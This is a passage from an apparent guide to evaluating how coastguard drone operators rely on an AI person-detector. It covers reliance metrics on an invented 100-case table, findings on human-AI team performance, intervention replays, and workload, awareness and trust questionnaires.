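Operators must also be free to switch the detector off during the test, as they can on the job. If the test forces them to use it, the station won't learn whether they would have abandoned it, or whether they know to stop using it on a rough night. The results should include the sessions in which they switched it off, because otherwise the comparison covers only the people who liked the detector.

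### Comparing an old presentation with a new one

The station can use the same set-up to test whether operators do better with the new performance sheet. One group of operators gets the old sheet, with its single accuracy figure, and a second group gets the new one. The station then compares how many people each group finds, how many needless launches it makes and how long it takes to launch.

Asking people to rate the two sheets is a poor substitute for testing how accurate they are with each one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people an AI's answers to visual puzzles in several formats. People rated a display of the AI's probabilities as significantly clearer than the explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate with it.

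A small station may have too few operators to get a clear answer. If the new sheet raised the share of the system's missed dummies that operators catch from 40% to 60%, each group would need about 97 missed dummies for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That figure assumes independent results, but results from the same operator tend to be similar. With ten missed dummies per operator and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same operator, each group would need about 19 operators. Most stations don't have 38 operators, so several could pool their results.

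Testing the same operators on both sheets takes fewer people, but they can't forget the new sheet once they have read it, so the old one has to come first. Any improvement might then be due to practice. Having half the operators use the old sheet in both rounds would show how much practice alone contributes.

### Measuring reliance on 100 cases

A total score shows whether the pair did well but not where it went wrong. To find that out, testers record the person's own answer, show the AI's advice, and then record the final answer. In this invented example, the questions have yes-or-no answers:

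| Before the person saw the advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the system was right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the person was right | 10 | 6 |
| Neither was right | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 |

The person alone gets 60 cases right, and the system alone gets 80. At least one of them is right in 90 cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would get 90 right. With the system's advice, the person gets 77 right, including 21 cases they got wrong alone, but gets 4 wrong that they had gotten right alone. They would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have gotten 80 right.

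Researchers have several ways to summarise such a table, and they give very different impressions:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance: switching to correct advice | 21 ÷ 30 | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance: keeping a correct answer against wrong advice | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Over-reliance, counting only disagreements | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Over-reliance, counting all wrong advice | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |
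| Under-reliance, counting only disagreements | 9 ÷ 30 | 30% |
| Under-reliance, counting all correct advice | 9 ÷ 80 | 11% |
| Agreement: final answers that match the advice | 85 ÷ 100 | 85% |
| Switching: answers the person changed | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% |

The two figures for over-reliance differ because of the ten cases in which the person and the system were both wrong from the start. Ten of the studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use the older approach, which counts these cases as over-reliance. The newer approach leaves them out because the person may not have relied on the advice.

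The pair loses nine cases because the person rejects correct advice and four because they accept wrong advice, which suggests that operators should be less sceptical. A trainer who looked only at the rates might conclude the opposite, because the over-reliance rate is higher than the under-reliance rate on either definition. The pair beats the system alone only when the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice. Here they keep a correct answer six times and reject correct advice nine times, so the pair gets three fewer cases right than the system alone.

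The score also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the nine pieces of advice the operator rejected were flags on real people, and the six answers the operator rightly kept were decisions not to launch for debris. With the earlier values of 100 for a lost person and 20 for a needless launch, the operator's judgement causes losses of 900 and prevents losses of 120. The station should therefore make separate tables for sectors with and without a person.

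Recording an answer before seeing the flag may itself change the result. According to the review, prompts that make people think before accepting advice have improved reliance in some experiments, and committing to an answer could work in the same way. The station could check for this by showing a second group the flags immediately, as operators see them at sea, and comparing the two groups' total scores.

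### How people and AI have performed together

The pattern in the invented table is common in real experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

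People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the analysis, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better at another. The AI alone was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI.

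*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, but found much the same. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. More than nine in ten comparisons did not test the AI alone, so they could not show whether the person was improving the AI's work or making it worse.

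Professionals can have the same difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement when they were not.

These averages may be too pessimistic about trained operators. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

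When people received both explanations and feedback, person-AI pairs tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. They are still a good reason for the coastguard to let operators practise with feedback before the test. The test should withhold feedback about misses, since operators at sea rarely get any.

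Experiments by Cohen and colleagues show that people can fail to use much of the correct advice an AI gives them. In the first, 27 people attempted up to 16 difficult visual puzzles and earned more for correct answers. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The screen described the AI as about 76% accurate. If that figure held for these puzzles, people would have done far better by accepting every answer. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but raised people's confidence.

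In a second experiment on similar puzzles, the researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, depending on the format, so no format did much better than accepting every AI answer. A simple rule of accepting the AI's answer when its first choice is well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the person's answer, would have scored 69.5%. The researchers calculated this from answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs to be tested separately.

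Explanations did help in the third experiment, which used logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten. People scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when it also explained its reasoning. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than a description of a visual pattern. Even so, people with explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. A station can't assume that explanations that help with one task will help with another.

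If the coastguard's pair does worse than the detector alone, dividing the work between them is usually a better first step than removing the operator. The law may require a person, and a test of ordinary searches may not include the rare disaster that only a person would prevent. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. The station already divides the work in one way, since operators search by eye on rough nights.

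### When stepping in makes things worse

Testers can measure the value of each intervention in an autonomous machine's work by working out what the machine would have done without it. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did this with 27 people who watched a simulated robot try to cover as much ground as possible in four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point and compared the area the robot covered with what it covered alone.

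Interventions generally helped in three of the tunnels. In the fourth, the robot did better without them. It had no serious trouble there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this.

The 11 novices tended to step in earlier than more experienced people, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. Overall, the novices' results did not differ significantly from those of the robot working alone. The 5 experienced operators covered the most ground, usually after giving the robot time to free itself, but they are too few to show how much experience helps.

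Of the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8, and people with intermediate experience 4.2. A station that let confident operators skip training would therefore have exempted some of the people who needed it most.

The coastguard can replay its drone flights in the same way. If an operator redirects the drone after 20 minutes, a simulation can continue the original route and count the dummies the drone would have found. The comparison depends on how accurate the simulation is, but without it the coastguard can't tell whether the operator improved the search or made it worse.

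### Situation awareness, workload and trust

Scores and replays show what operators did. To find out why, testers also measure what operators knew, how busy they were and what they thought of the system.

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. For the coastguard, these might be "Which sectors have unopened flags?", "Which flag has the least time left?" and "Where will the person in sector 87 be in 20 minutes?" The questions cover perceiving, understanding and anticipating, so the answers show which of the three has failed.

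Freezing the task interrupts the work and is impossible in a real search. It also tests memory, so an operator who knows where to look something up can score badly. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids these problems by leaving the screens on and asking questions during the work. The operator signals that they are ready, then answers. A long delay before the signal suggests a heavy workload, and a long delay between the signal and the answer suggests that the operator had to search for the information. But the questions add to the work, and asking about an unopened flag reminds the operator to open it.

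For workload, the usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how badly they think they performed, effort and frustration. Testers either average the six or weight them by which ones the operator considers most important:

| | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
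| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |

The plain average is 50 and the weighted average is 64, so a report should state which it uses. Neither has an agreed limit above which work becomes unsafe. The index is more useful for comparing two displays with the same operators. Because people fill it in afterwards, one rating for a four-hour shift can obscure ten frantic minutes. Testers should also ask for a rating straight after the busiest part.

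The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, which operators rate from 1 to 7 in a minute or two. Four concern how well they understand the system, including its limitations, and five concern how well they think it performs. A high score doesn't mean the trust is deserved, since an operator could give top marks to a bad detector. Asking about calm days and rough nights separately is more informative. The detector finds 97% of people on calm days and 40% on rough nights, so an operator who gives both the same score has missed the most important information on the performance sheet.

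People's opinions of a system can also change when the system hasn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes a study in which people reviewed the output of a simulated object detector. Those who corrected the boxes it drew around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought it was getting worse over time, though its accuracy stayed constant. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, people thought the system was improving, though its accuracy was also constant. A fall in the station's trust scores may therefore be due to a new reporting form rather than a worse detector.

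Because each method has gaps, testers should combine them. Suppose the logs show that an operator left 40% of weak flags unopened. The ratings and an interview could point to quite different causes:

| Workload rating | Trust rating | In the interview, the operator explains that | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The radio took up all the time | Add a second person |
| Low | Low | Weak flags are always whitecaps | Show how many were people |
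| Low | High | Weak flags seemed optional | Rewrite the instruction |

The interviewer should speak to operators soon after the session, with the recording on screen, and ask about particular flags. When asked in general why they ignore alarms, operators may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with what they did.

### Asking operators to predict the next failure

An operator can do well in a test without understanding the system, perhaps because the test contained no unusual conditions. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) cite research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked. They also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking operators whether they understand the system is not much use.

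They suggest a prediction task instead. The operator sees a new case, predicts what the system will do, rates their confidence and gives a reason. Whether the detector finds a single dummy is partly luck, so the question could be "Of ten people in water like this, how many would it find?" The right answer is about four on a rough night and nearly ten on a calm day. An operator who answers seven for the night and nine for the day knows that the detector does worse at night but not how much worse, and may keep relying on it then.

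Testers should then ask what the operator would do, because knowing about a failure and knowing how to respond are different skills:

| Prediction | Action | What the station should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Test again after the next update |
| Right | Wrong | Practise the procedure |
| Wrong | Right | Explain the reason for the rule and test it in new conditions |
| Wrong | Wrong | Retrain the operator before the next shift |

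An operator who gives the right action for the wrong reason can easily go unnoticed. An operator might search by eye on rough nights because the sheet requires it, but believe that cold affects the camera. That operator would probably trust the detector on a warm, rough night.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, since people who do well on one do not always do well on another. They also suggest giving people an explanation that contains mistakes and seeing whether they find them. The coastguard could plant three errors in a copy of the performance sheet, such as "You may leave silent sectors alone at night". Another suggestion is to ask open questions about when the system might fail. The answers can reveal conditions that the developer never tested, because operators know, for example, that gulls gather on wreckage at dawn.

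Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 representative people are enough for the detailed questions. If the people who understand the system best also perform best, later tests can measure performance alone.

### Is trust worth measuring?

Researchers disagree about whether these tests should include trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The combat identification experiments support this view, since beliefs about the aid were only loosely related to reliance on it. If this view is right, a station that wants to know whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice should count how often they do each.

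Benk and Sokol object that calibrated trust suits only decisions with known options and right answers. Their objection also applies to the reliance measures, because nobody can fill in a table of 100 cases without knowing the right answer in each. Replacing the trust questionnaire with a count of good and bad decisions therefore doesn't answer the objection.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. Accepting an AI's advice is only one way to choose. The hiker in their example could also have waited for the fog to clear or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision partly by whether the person framed the problem well and chose a suitable way to solve it. They concede that this is hard to apply, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury.

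Trust ratings are worth keeping because reliance measures cover only the situations in the test, and an operator who distrusts the detector may quietly stop using it a month later. DoD's guidebook on AI recommends testing trust during development, which can reveal such distrust early enough to avoid costly rework.

Some researchers combine users' behavior and ratings into a single measure of trust. Ding and colleagues built a prototype that estimates a user's trust during work, mostly from whether the user accepts its outputs and partly from the user's ratings. The estimate stays current, but it can't help explain why someone accepts an output, because acceptance is already part of the score.

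The coastguard should judge the detector test by how many people are found and how many launches are needless, use the reliance counts to see where decisions went wrong, and treat trust ratings as one clue to the cause. A rise in trust should never count as a pass, because the sheet succeeds if operators who read it stop trusting the detector on rough nights.

A decision such as when to call off a search may have no right answer to score it against. The station can still have experienced coordinators review which options the operator considered, what questions the operator asked and whether the operator noticed what information the detector couldn't provide. The reviewers should not know whether anyone was later found alive, because knowing would bias their judgement.
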